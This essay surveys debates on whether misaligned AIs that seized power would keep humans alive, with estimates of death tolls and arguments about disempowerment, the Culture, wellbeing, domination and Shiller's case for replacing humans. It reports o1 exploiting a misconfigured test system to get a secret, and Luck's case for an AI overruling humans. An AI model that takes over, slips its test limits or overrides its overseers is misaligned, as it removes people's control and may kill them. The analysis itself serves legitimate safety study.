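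The analogy compares the sunlight reaching Earth only with the Sun's total output. Once AIs had reached other galaxies, leaving the same gap for Earth's sunlight would take a far smaller fraction of their energy. Yudkowsky's argument still applies however small that fraction is, because an AI with no interest in humans has no reason to give up any energy for them. He grants that an AI with such an interest could easily keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would power everyone's body, and far more sunlight than that falls on the Earth.

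Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gives a second reason in *But why would the AI kill us?* Humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks taking humans apart would be easier than watching them all forever. A reply in the discussion disputes this comparison, arguing that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body, and that the AIs would need much the same security technology everywhere else anyway.

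Humans might hope to trade their labor for the sunlight they need. Economists since David Ricardo have argued that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky objects that this result assumes that both parties continue to exist. If the weaker party's land is worth more than its labor, the stronger party gains more by taking the land, as Europeans often did in the Americas. Horses had the same problem when cars arrived. Their population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, and most of those that remain are kept because people like them. Soares and Yudkowsky discuss the example in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

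None of this would matter if AIs stopped at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky thinks that developers would regard such an AI as a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also thinks that training on hard problems makes AIs persistent. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to steal a secret from a program that had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the secret. This shows persistence within a task, but it would take a much longer argument to show that an AI would seek all of the Sun's energy. If there are many AIs, however, only one has to seek it for the problem to arise, unless the others stop it.

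### What "caring slightly" means

Both sides therefore agree that survival depends on whether the AIs care about humans. Soares believes that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as making it share human values. Christiano finds this overconfident because humans, the only available example of highly intelligent minds, have messy preferences that include a little concern for a great many things. He can see how someone might put the chance that AIs care slightly as low as 50%, but not 10%.

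Part of the disagreement is about arithmetic. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes describes an AI that loses one unit of value for each living human it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it can use for its own ends. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing eight million stars, so the commenter expects it to spare them. But by Ord's figures, a year of delay loses about 300 billion stars, so this AI would accept a delay of only about 14 minutes to spare everyone. If sparing them took longer, it would kill them even though it sincerely prefers that they live.

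Greenblatt uses "slight concern" to mean that an AI is willing to spend a billionth or a trillionth of whatever it has, no matter how much that turns out to be. He thinks many people have motives of this kind, since even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would make that trade. An AI's values could be linear or bounded in scale, as human ethical views can be. An AI with linear values would regard the loss of a quarter of a galaxy as an enormous sacrifice.

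AIs could also care about humans in a way that humans would hate. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Soares and Yudkowsky warn against assuming that niceness is a single scale, so that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time will hand over a respectable share of its resources. In their view, most ways of being slightly humanlike don't lead to a slightly nice future. Soares compares such AIs to people who care about nature. If those people had the power, they might stop wild animals from suffering or adjust the landscape to their own taste, and the result would no longer be the nature they started with. AIs with a similar fondness for humanity might produce a facsimile of it. The supplement's *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* adds that it would be horrible for humans if AIs valued them as curiosities or relics.

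Christiano answers that people care, a little, about actual cows getting what those cows want, and not only about the look of cows, which better cow-shaped objects could provide. If AIs had the same attitude toward humans, improving humans against their will would go against what the AIs cared about. This fairly describes how people feel about some animals, but people also keep billions of animals in conditions those animals would never choose. Christiano replies that people kill cows to get something they want, and the question for AIs is whether they would kill humans for almost nothing.

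AIs might also spare humans because others would offer them something in return. Greenblatt guesses that this accounts for about 60% of the case for slight concern, and the AIs' own kindness for the rest. The trade might be with aliens whom the AIs meet later, or with distant civilisations that never make contact. In the second case, which philosophers call acausal trade, each party keeps its side of a bargain because it can work out what the others would do. Soares agrees that AIs might store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens, but he points out that most people would regard being scanned and stored as death. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gives all these reasons together, including kindness, no more than about 10–15%.

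AIs that really cared about humans might still fail to keep them alive. Greenblatt gives the example of impatient AIs, which care much more about a month now than about a billionth of the distant future. AIs might also have so many goals that they never act on a very small concern for humans. And if several AIs were racing one another, any that paused for humans might end up with much less territory. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days could make one side lose a war, though it would hardly matter to a united AI civilisation.

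### The estimates

Greenblatt estimates the death toll by adding up separate causes. He thinks it 85% likely that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and 30% likely that they would have a much larger one. He initially gives about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. Allowing for all this, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills most people at 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%. The possibility that AIs actively want to kill people, or do something equivalent to killing them, adds a few percentage points. So does the takeover itself, since an AI that isn't sure of winning might release a pandemic. Altogether, he expects half of all people to die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

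He counts a person as dead if AIs change them without consent into someone very different, or upload them when they would object on reflection. He counts a person who willingly becomes an upload as still alive. Extinction means that takeover causes every human to die in this sense within 300 years.

Estimates like these are easy to misread because some of them assume that a takeover has happened and others don't.

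| Who | Estimate | Conditional on |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt (2025) | 50% of people die on average; 25% chance of extinction | AIs seizing effectively all power |
| Greenblatt, in an earlier comment | 50% chance that AIs kill over 99% of people, later cut to 20% | Takeover by misaligned AIs |
| Christiano (2023) | 22% chance of takeover; 11% chance that most humans die because of one | Nothing; allows for efforts at prevention |
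| Levin | 89% of people die on average | Takeover |
| Levin | 29% chance of extinction or a tiny captive remnant | Nothing |
| Nesov | 15–30% chance of extinction; most of the remainder is permanent disempowerment | Nothing |
| Buck Shlegeris (2026) | 35% chance of takeover within ten years | Nothing |

Christiano's two figures together imply about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most people, which is close to Greenblatt's view. Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt, mostly shares his estimate of how many people a takeover would kill. All of these numbers are guesses. Christiano says his own vary from day to day, and that only one of them, the chance that humans build AIs that take over, has much to do with his work.

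Levin, a commenter on Greenblatt's notes, disagrees that a takeover would kill about half of humanity. He expects that it would most likely kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People who saw the oceans start to boil would fight, and either they would win early or the AIs would exterminate them to remove the threat. Hospitals, power grids and armies limit deaths until they collapse, after which deaths rise sharply. Levin compares this pattern to air accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill a proportion in between.

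Greenblatt's headline figure of 50% is an average, which doesn't require half of humanity to die in any one outcome, so clustering alone doesn't refute it. Clustering does count against his breakdown, in which takeovers that stop short of extinction still kill about 35% of people on average. The air accident comparison is also less persuasive than it looks, because society-wide disasters have often had middling death tolls. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. The argument that resistance would lead to extermination assumes that AIs would find resistance dangerous, but AIs with overwhelming power could simply disarm people.

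### The loss that nobody can repair

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if the AIs spare humans and treat them well, the only remaining loss would be humans' tiny share of material resources. A superintelligence could make almost everything else go well with few resources, but no advance in technology creates more matter.

Nesov believes that people who treat this outcome as a success are thinking of humans as they are now. Someone who expects to live for 80 years, and who has no influence on the distant future anyway, wouldn't notice a loss if AIs took the other galaxies, but someone who might live for trillions of years and grow into a superintelligence would eventually need more resources than humans had left. Nesov therefore judges the outcome by whether individual humans end up with at least a star each, or the equivalent in computing power, regardless of whether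 the AIs seized the galaxies, bought them or got there first.

One commenter replies that they care more about guarantees for existing people than about creating more happy people. They would not call it a tragedy if 90% of the galaxy went to alien purposes and 10% to human flourishing, even though ten times as many happy people could have lived. Nesov answers that humans shouldn't expect anything like 10%, or even 1%, just because they were here first.

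Others doubt that the middle outcome is stable, because it requires AIs that care enough to keep humans alive but too little to give them a real share of power. That range is narrow, since AIs that cared slightly less would let humans die out and AIs that cared slightly more might share power. Nesov's comparison makes the range seem wider. He thinks that if humans discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, they would not let it die out or treat it badly when protecting it was safe and took few resources. Humans could easily feel that way and still keep the rest of the planet for themselves, much as countries today maintain nature reserves but keep the rest of their land for human use.

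The octopuses would still have to worry about the future, because their safety would depend on their protectors' descendants also wanting to protect them. Competition among AIs might gradually eliminate a motive that brings them no advantage, as in Bostrom's evolutionary scenario. Nesov's essay relies on AIs being able to keep their values from drifting. Humans would have no other protection, so their niche would last only as long as the AIs' good will.

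### Is 20% enough?

Yudkowsky once defined an "okay" outcome of advanced AI as one that achieves at least 20% of the value it could have. When readers asked why he chose that number, he called it arbitrary and personal. He said that, given how bad the prospects looked, he would gladly take anything over 20%, but would keep looking for something better if offered much less.

One reader thought that 0.00002% would feel great. That is a millionth of Yudkowsky's threshold, but on Armstrong and Sandberg's count it comes to about 800 galaxies, or 10,000 stars for each person now alive. Another reader compared the choice to playing Russian roulette while holding a lottery ticket, where someone who survives but doesn't win has still had an okay day. On this view, the gap between extinction and a tiny share is far wider than the gap between a tiny share and a fifth of everything. The logarithmic illustration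 is consistent with this, since it gives 800 galaxies a score of 80% and a fifth of all galaxies a score of 98%.

Yudkowsky's side replies that both amounts feel infinite today, so people can't yet sense the difference. They might sense it if they learned that their lives could have been a million times better and that someone else had decided the lesser version was good enough. This argument is strongest for people whose lives can keep improving as their resources grow. For anyone else, having a million times the resources would not make life a million times better, and the complaint is really on behalf of people who never came to exist.

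Yudkowsky's threshold concerns value, so flourishing nonhuman minds could in principle count toward it, but he and Soares don't expect any. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they predict that galaxies reshaped by AIs built in a hurry would probably be empty and lifeless, and horrifying even to someone with very broad sympathies. If they are right, a small human reserve could not bring the total near 20%.

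### Preventing a takeover or surviving one

The choice of standard also affects which work is most urgent. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance that humans would survive one. One project would cut the chance of takeover to 29%. Another would leave that chance unchanged but raise the chance of surviving a takeover to 70%.

Let T be the chance of takeover, s the chance that humans survive one, and c the value of the survivors' future, on a scale where a future without a takeover is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. Then the expected value is

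V = (1 − T) + T × s × c

On a linear view, if the AIs' own aims are worthless and survivors keep a billionth of all resources, c is one billionth. If all that counts is whether people now living survive, c is 1. The projects then gain the following amounts:

| What counts | Takeover falls from 30% to 29% | Survival rises from 50% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, on the linear view | 0.01 | 6×10^-11 |
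| Survival of living people | 0.005 | 0.06 |

Preventing takeover is about 170 million times better by the first measure, but helping people survive a takeover is 12 times better by the second. With eight billion people alive, helping people survive a takeover saves 480 million of them on average, while preventing takeover saves 40 million.

The priorities reverse where c is about 15%. Anyone who thinks a safe but powerless humanity is worth more than that share of the future it lost should choose the second project. In the logarithmic illustration, a billionth of all resources gives a c of 73%, so survival takes priority. If value instead rises with the square root of resources, c is only about 0.003%, and nearly everything should still go into prevention. If the AIs' aims had some value but less than human ones, both gains in the linear row would shrink in the same proportion and their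 order would stay the same.

The comparison is generous to the second project because it sets a 20-point rise in the chance of survival against a one-point fall in the chance of takeover. Point for point, even someone who counts only living people should prefer prevention, since a point off the chance of takeover gains 0.005 and a point on the chance of survival gains 0.003. By that measure, the second project is better only if each point takes less than about 60% as much effort. The dispute about slight concern affects whether that is possible. If Soares is right that a little kindness is almost as hard to build into AIs as full agreement with human values, a 20-point gain can't be had with little effort. If Christiano is right that a little kindness could easily arise by accident, a modest effort might make it more reliable. Such an effort might also make takeover less likely, which the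 example leaves out.

Greenblatt says that for most worldviews, whether takeover would kill 25% of people or 90% shouldn't change anyone's actions much. This is almost exactly true on the linear view, where lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point is worth 0.01 either way. Someone who counts living people might reasonably care a good deal, because the same reduction is worth 0.0025 if takeover kills 25% of them and 0.009 if it kills 90%.

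### Whether survival counts as doom

In the example, a person who counts every takeover as doom would report a 30% chance of doom, and one who counts only extinction would report 15%, even though they could agree on how likely each outcome is.

Christiano uses "extinction risk" for dying and "existential risk" for ending up with a bad future, and he puts takeover in the second category whether or not anyone dies. This is partly why he gives a 46% chance that humanity will irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only a 20% chance that most humans will die in that time. Survival on a tiny share also fails Yudkowsky's threshold. Soares agrees that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would be confined to the solar system, but he thinks confinement unlikely. Levin's 29% estimate covers both extinction and a few humans surviving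 in a zoo. Greenblatt keeps extinction separate and describes survivors of a takeover as disempowered, in a future that is probably much worse than it could have been. Nesov avoids the question of labels by naming the outcome, and complains that almost nobody treats it as a serious concern.

Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Its author, who helped develop the idea of gradual disempowerment, thinks it could be more likely than not that humans lose all power and then die out, quickly or slowly. On that view, a lasting niche for powerless humans is hardly worth planning for.

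Less committed readers tend to use the word "doom" more narrowly. In a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum at the end of 2025, 21 people chose the mildest scenario they would call doom, and about 80% of them did not count disempowerment as doom. The person who ran the poll disagreed. He would use the word even for a bloodless takeover in which human welfare rose rapidly, if the AIs kept humans from settling space.

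A survey in February 2026 asked attendees of a summit on existential risk to estimate the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. Among the 59 who allowed publication, the median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The organisers had invited people who already worked on these risks, and one critic thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. The question also combined two outcomes that some respondents judged very differently. One put extinction below 10% and permanent disempowerment much higher, but added that a disempowered humanity might not mean a bad future. Another would not count humans as disempowered if their considered preferences still had a major influence, even with no humans of the present kind left.

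## Humans well cared for but without influence: the Culture and similar societies

A human niche that is safe, comfortable and as large as its people want could still be a bad place to live if they decide nothing of importance. This problem is separate from how long the niche would last and from the resources lost outside it. The novelist Iain M. Banks spent much of his career writing about a society that raises it, the Culture. The Culture is a civilisation of humanoid species and AIs, and the most powerful AIs, called Minds, run its starships and larger settlements.

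Banks puts the Culture's population at thirty trillion in *A few notes on The Culture* (1994). Its people live for 350 to 400 years in perfect health, can switch off pain, and have glands that release drugs into the blood on command. The Culture has no money or laws, and work is a hobby. Most people live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across that orbit a star and spin to produce gravity. A full Orbital holds 50 billion people, and the Earth contains enough matter to make 1,500 Orbitals. By these figures, everyone in the Culture could live on 600 Orbitals made from 40% of the Earth's matter.

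Formally, the citizens are in charge. Anyone can call a referendum on anything, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. An AI usually carries out the decision, while humans take turns as liaison officers. Some of these votes matter. Before the Culture's war with the Idirans, each ship and habitat voted on whether to fight, and the minority declared itself neutral. But Banks describes the levers of power as "extremely widely distributed, and very short", and *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, an essay in The New Atlantis, says that the Minds govern. Starships don't need their human passengers, whose status Banks puts somewhere between that of guests, pets and parasites.

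In defending this society, he first argues that it exploits no one. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery. The AIs find existence rewarding because earlier AIs designed them that way, and they help the humans willingly. But Banks accepts that comfort isn't enough, because people "hate to feel useless" and would find a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty. His remedy is Contact, a small branch of the Culture that seeks out less fortunate civilisations and tries to improve them. Its good works let everyone else feel useful vicariously.

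Banks also thinks a planned economy can be better than a market, but only if ordinary citizens play a continual and decisive part in setting its goals. This is hard to reconcile with citizens having very short levers, which don't sound decisive.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) compares the Culture to Narnia, where four children help the lion Aslan defeat a witch, though Aslan could have managed without them. The Minds likewise don't need the Culture's humans, who are no longer the main characters in their own story. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds nearby, and expects many would prefer it.

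He doesn't think Contact solves the problem. The Minds could do Contact's work better and faster, so the humans' part in it is a token role invented for them. Rescuing people also can't give life a lasting meaning, since one day there may be nobody left to rescue. He argues that either life in the Culture is good enough to need no outside justification or someone should change it.

That dilemma is a little too simple, because life in the Culture could be well worth living and still be better with some useful work in it. Banks needs only this weaker claim, although a passage Yudkowsky quotes from Banks's novel *Consider Phlebas* calls good works the Culture's "sole justification".

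Yudkowsky doesn't want to ban minds greater than human, but he would start with a superintelligence that isn't conscious, if anyone can build one, because creating a new kind of conscious being can't be undone. Existing people would then become more intelligent, at whatever pace was good for them, and eventually decide what sort of galaxy to create. They might fill it with Minds, or with new people whose emotional makeup would keep them from feeling overshadowed.

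One reader replied that among six billion people, somebody would want to grow as fast as possible. The first human to become a Mind could then make everyone else's efforts superfluous, unless something held that person back because the others weren't ready. Another reader argued that humans need the Minds to protect them from people who want to seize power. Yudkowsky's unconscious superintelligence could perhaps provide both the restraint and the protection, but even without consciousness it could still solve every important problem itself. His plan would give people back a central role only if the superintelligence left them real problems to solve.

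### The protector god and the zookeeper

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures with advanced AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them. In three of the twelve, an AI rules over humans and keeps them alive.

| Scenario | What the AI does | How the humans see it |
|---|---|---|
| Protector god | Makes people happy while preserving their feeling of control | Many doubt that it exists |
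| Benevolent dictator | Openly runs society and enforces strict rules | Most approve |
| Zookeeper | Keeps some humans around | They feel like zoo animals and lament their fate |

Humans have no real power in any of these futures. The zookeeper scenario fails the niche standard because its captives are miserable. If the protector god's people are far better off, kind treatment must be the reason, since neither group has real influence. The comparison therefore shows that treatment matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that influence is unimportant.

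The protector god also has to deceive people. A doctor who believes she has cured a disease may have succeeded only because the god placed the answer where she would find it. She might be as happy as a doctor who found it unaided, but still be horrified to learn the truth. The benevolent dictator does not need to deceive people, but Tegmark imagines that some of its subjects would resent having no say in humanity's future, even though their lives are like a permanent cruise.

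### What each theory of wellbeing counts as a loss

How bad it is to have no influence depends on what makes a life go well. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, distinguishes theories based on pleasure, on satisfied desires, and on a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

Hedonism, the pleasure theory, implies that people in the Culture lose nothing unless feeling useless makes them unhappy, and the Minds could probably prevent that. Many people would count this against hedonism, which also implies that the deceived doctor loses nothing by being deceived. Bostrom thinks they dismiss pleasure too easily. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, he suggests that pleasure might be the most important single thing in a utopia, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they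 could sample the pleasures advanced technology would offer.

On a desire theory, whether people lose anything by lacking influence depends on what they want. If a Mind cures a disease first, someone who wanted to be the one to cure it loses something, while someone who only wanted the disease gone does not. The desire to do something oneself is hard to satisfy in any society, because it is often a desire to stand out. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that first place in a contest stays scarce however advanced technology becomes. Individual influence also shrinks as the population grows. Even without Minds, each of thirty trillion equal votes would count for 1/3,750 as much as a vote in a referendum of everyone on Earth today.

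A Mind could also satisfy people by changing what they want. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggests surrounding existing people with new digital people who care little about status and sincerely admire them. Anyone who counts whatever desires people end up with has to approve of this. One can object by counting only the desires people would keep on reflection, but must then explain which of a Mind's influences are legitimate.

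The loss is clearest under objective-list theories. *Positive Alignment* gives relationships, autonomy, accomplishment and understanding as typical items on the list. Life in the Culture could offer plenty of friendship and understanding, but much less accomplishment and perhaps less autonomy, so whether it is better overall depends on how the items combine. Suppose an ordinary life today scores 5 out of 10 for enjoyment, relationships, understanding and accomplishment, while a life in the Culture scores 9 for the first three and 1 for accomplishment. If the scores add up, the Culture comes out ahead by 28 to 20. If they multiply, because each good is worth little without the others, it is ahead by only 729 to 625. With no accomplishment at all, the Culture still has the higher sum, 27 to 20, but its product is zero. Someone who thinks the goods multiply therefore needs to know whether the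 Minds leave people a little real accomplishment or none.

### Living well without influence today

*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* replies that most people already live well without influence, which also applies to the Culture. In *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander extends the point to meaning in life. He writes that most people aren't revolutionising society but just getting by, and that they could go on doing so in utopia while also feeling constant bliss.

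This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a good life requires a place in history. Yudkowsky could reply that he is worried about humanity's role, and that people can take pride in that role even if they never shape events themselves. That seems a small good compared with centuries of health and pleasure, and many people may not care about it.

The comparison with today is a weaker reply to the charge that the Culture's humans are useless. A nurse or a bus driver may have no effect on history, but other people would be worse off without them, and their children need them. In the Culture, a Mind could drive the bus, nurse the patient and perhaps bring up the child, so its humans could lose the sense in which people without influence today are still needed.

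### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about this second loss. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom separates two problems. "Shallow redundancy" is the loss of paid work. Bostrom thinks a good culture of leisure could make up for it with hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation. "Deep redundancy" also takes away the point of effort outside work. Nobody needs to exercise if tiny robots can condition the body during sleep, or to study if an AI can put knowledge directly into the brain.

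Bostrom compares the things people have to do, such as paying the rent and brushing their teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. He worries that without such needs to give their lives shape, people might become contented blobs. His first answer is that even a life without purpose could be rich in pleasure, beauty and understanding. His second is "artificial purpose". A golfer adopts the pointless goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes and a rule against carrying it there by hand, which makes a real activity possible. People in utopia could likewise adopt goals that include not asking an AI for help.

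Games can't replace every kind of achievement. *David Udell's Shortform*, a set of online notes, points out that AIs could leave some mathematics unexplored or some evil undefeated for humans to deal with, but that this would defeat the purpose. Someone who asks for a danger to be left in place so that she can fight it is not being benevolent, and a discovery that an AI carefully avoided spoiling is hardly a pioneering one. This also counts against Yudkowsky's plan if his superintelligence could solve the problems it leaves to people. People would still gain real skill and understanding, as a student does from a problem the teacher has already solved.

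Bostrom also looks for purposes that depend on who does something. An article in The Independent reports that one of his five "rings of defence" against futility is "sociocultural entanglement", which includes caring for a loved one or making a gift by hand. A machine can't make a gift that is valuable because a particular friend made it. In his review, Alexander adds religious ritual, since a robot can't fast on someone's behalf, and keeping a promise to a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. Alexander is less impressed by the idea of one person committing to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb matters to someone.

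Personal ties look like the most promising of these answers because people already rely on them. Udell suggests utopia could offer plenty of meaning if what counts is doing something significant within one's own part of the culture. But even this depends on people continuing to prefer one another's company to that of AIs. In the *Clearer Thinking* interview, the host mentions a friend who would rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but says this isn't true of all her friends. Bostrom agrees that if AIs became better companions, people would lose one more way to be useful.

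Alexander doubts that sport would survive either. If science could predict exactly how much anyone would lift after a given course of training, a weightlifting contest would have little suspense. He prefers Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones without utopia, where a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. These zones would raise hard questions, such as whether to rescue a climber who has given up the right to rescue but now begs for it. Alexander thinks politics could remain a source of meaning if people had such questions to settle. This would require the Minds to let people settle them.

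Hammerton finds much of this persuasive but incomplete. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Bostrom admits that people in deep utopia would not meet this standard, but replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton notes that Bostrom doesn't defend this reply systematically against rival theories or say how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a given loss of meaning.

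### A kind master is still a master

The theories of wellbeing measure how well people's lives go. Philip Pettit's account of freedom provides grounds for complaint even if their lives go perfectly. *Digital Domination* (2025) illustrates this with a slave whose kind master never interferes. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, the slave is free. Pettit's republican theory holds that he isn't, because the master could interfere at any moment. Under this theory, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the person subjected to it has no control over it.

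Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a friendly superintelligence would dominate everyone in this way. It might consult people and give excellent reasons for its decisions, but citizens are free under a government only if they can also check its power, as a last resort by overthrowing it. An AI that never wanted to harm people would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. Sparrow also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. He expects that humans would fail it and would try to please the AI much as dogs try to please their owners.

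The Culture's referenda would not obviously give its humans influence. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that an independent central bank is acceptable partly because legislators can change its mandate and occasionally do. A right to overrule means little to people who lack the practical ability to use it. The usual republican remedy for domination is to reform the institution, but reform can't remove a gap in ability.

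Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would equally give people reason to hope that there is no God, since even a perfectly good God could interfere at will. Luck then imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. The attack goes ahead unless humanity's AI can act against human interests and stop it. Luck argues that the future in which the AI stops the attack is better, even though the AI dominates humans. Luck adds that parents also dominate their children, and that a world that made this impossible would deprive children of care and intimacy. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them when that is right.

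Luck's example justifies a power to prevent atrocities, but the Minds have far more power than that. The "gatekeeper" AI in another of Tegmark's scenarios is closer to what the example supports. It interferes only as much as it must to prevent a second superintelligence, though this permanently halts technological progress. Luck's argument also treats lost freedom as a real loss that the benefits outweigh, so it doesn't show that humans under a good ruler lose nothing.

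A better defence of the Minds is that they could free people from one another. Sparrow observes that many women and employees already know what it is like to live at another person's whim. In the Culture nobody depends on a spouse's money or a boss's approval, and a drone follows a murderer for life to stop him killing again. Luck quotes a passage in which Pettit wonders whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain a true republic. A person with several petty masters today might be much freer under one distant and kindly master, even by republican standards.

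Making the Minds obey humans would have its own drawbacks. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that if highly capable AIs can flourish, building them to be subordinate would badly damage their chances of doing so. Subordinate AIs would also be more likely to obey people with wicked aims. If the AIs follow their own good judgement instead, humans may do well but can't guarantee their own welfare.

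### Keeping human agency

Some writers on AI safety treat the loss of human agency as a disaster in its own right. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* argues that superintelligent agents would probably bring about a kind of existential catastrophe even if they did what their users intended, because a good future depends on individual and group autonomy. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, a 2023 essay, proposes that researchers aim directly to preserve human control over the world. It argues that work on giving AIs an accurate picture of human values neglects how those values may change.

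A 2025 forum post, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, argues that superintelligence doesn't inherently take away human agency. People make decisions even though the laws of physics determine and carry out everything they do. An AI could likewise predict someone's choices or act on them without making them for that person. According to the post, the real danger is that an AI could remake the person, so that the decisions would then be somebody else's.

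The post defines a person's legitimate decisions by considering every life the person might have led under every possible influence. It excludes lives in which something rewrites the person's mind, and keeps those in which the person thinks undisturbed or improves gently with benign help. The person's legitimate decision is what they decide across the remaining lives, taken together. An AI can't make this decision for them, because a decision is theirs only if it depends on how they would decide. Humans therefore remain necessary for settling what they themselves want.

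A commenter objected that people would defer to the AI and never develop the skills on which free will depends. The post's author replied that the imagined lives would be enough to guide people towards greater abilities. This may preserve the influence of human values, but it offers little to someone who wants to do things, since the decisive choices could all be made in imagined lives. It also gives the AI no reason to listen to humans. The post accepts that a superintelligence might ignore them, and compares this to an asteroid strike.

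*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) starts from how people look after one another. A good caregiver helps the other person become independent rather than aiming at a fixed result, and sometimes refuses what that person wants now for their own good. Minds that cared for people this way would sometimes tell them to work things out for themselves. Yudkowsky complains that the Culture's Minds never do this. But parents expect their children to grow up and become their equals, and humans could become the Minds' equals only if they were willing to become something like Minds.

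### Sandberg's quiet village

Many people might be willing to change their biology and desires. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* criticises *Deep Utopia* for picturing humans who keep both in a world where they could change them. In The Conversation's *Cyborgs v holdout humans* (2022), the futurist Anders Sandberg predicts that people who enhance themselves will eventually become one or more new species, while others refuse on principle and declare themselves the "real humans". He imagines that in a million years, fewer humans than today will live on an Earth that has mostly returned to wilderness, with trillions of artificial minds in the Sahara and many more in orbit around the Sun.

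Sandberg compares the holdouts to the Amish, whose simple way of life is made possible and protected by the surrounding United States. If a good life consists of close relationships in a peaceful, prosperous and sustainable community, he writes, nobody needs strange posthumans. The quiet little village only has to keep working, "perhaps protected by unseen automation".

The villagers would decide nothing about the wider world, but they could be much more useful than the Culture's humans. Because they refuse outside help, someone has to bake the bread and look after the sick, or other villagers would suffer. But if the automation secretly saves every failing harvest, the villagers live under a small protector god, and their hard work makes less difference than they think. If it only keeps out invaders and asteroids, they still have to feed themselves.

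Pettit's complaint would remain, and the comparison with the Amish makes Sandberg's villagers seem better protected than they would be. The Amish are citizens who can vote and sue. In 1972 they won a US Supreme Court case that let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The villagers would need a court that could rule against their protectors and enforce the ruling. Their children would also need to be able to leave, since they never refused anything themselves. In Banks's Culture, anyone who dislikes the life can leave for another civilisation.

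## Replacement by better successors, with no humans left

Sandberg's villagers are so few that their extinction would hardly change the future as a whole. Suppose they stop having children and the last of them dies peacefully in old age. The artificial minds around them carry on, with lives better than any human life has been. If those minds had values of their own, then *h*, the share that human values govern, was already close to zero, so the villagers' death makes almost no difference to the total in the linear formula. By the niche standard, the world has gone from a success to a complete failure. Yet nobody suffered violence or theft, and everyone who remains is happy. Anyone who still thinks the world has become worse must think that human survival has value apart from how well anyone's life goes.

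### Shiller's argument

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that people should aim for a world like this. His argument has five premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, love, creativity and insight.
2. Designers can leave out the flaws that evolution gave humans, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy, so these minds will have much better lives.
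3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial minds will make better use of them than humans do.
4. People should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations when this costs them comparatively little, even if it changes who those generations are.
5. Humanity could come to an end at little cost to the people alive at the time.

Shiller concludes that once such minds are possible, people should engineer human extinction and devote the resources to those minds. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could be much smaller than the last. If every couple had one child, eight billion people would dwindle to one after 33 generations, or about a thousand years. The last humans would have their artificial successors for company. Shiller claims only that stepping aside would be the decent thing for the species to do. He doesn't say that anyone has a duty to take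 part, and he would let people go on having children if they wished.

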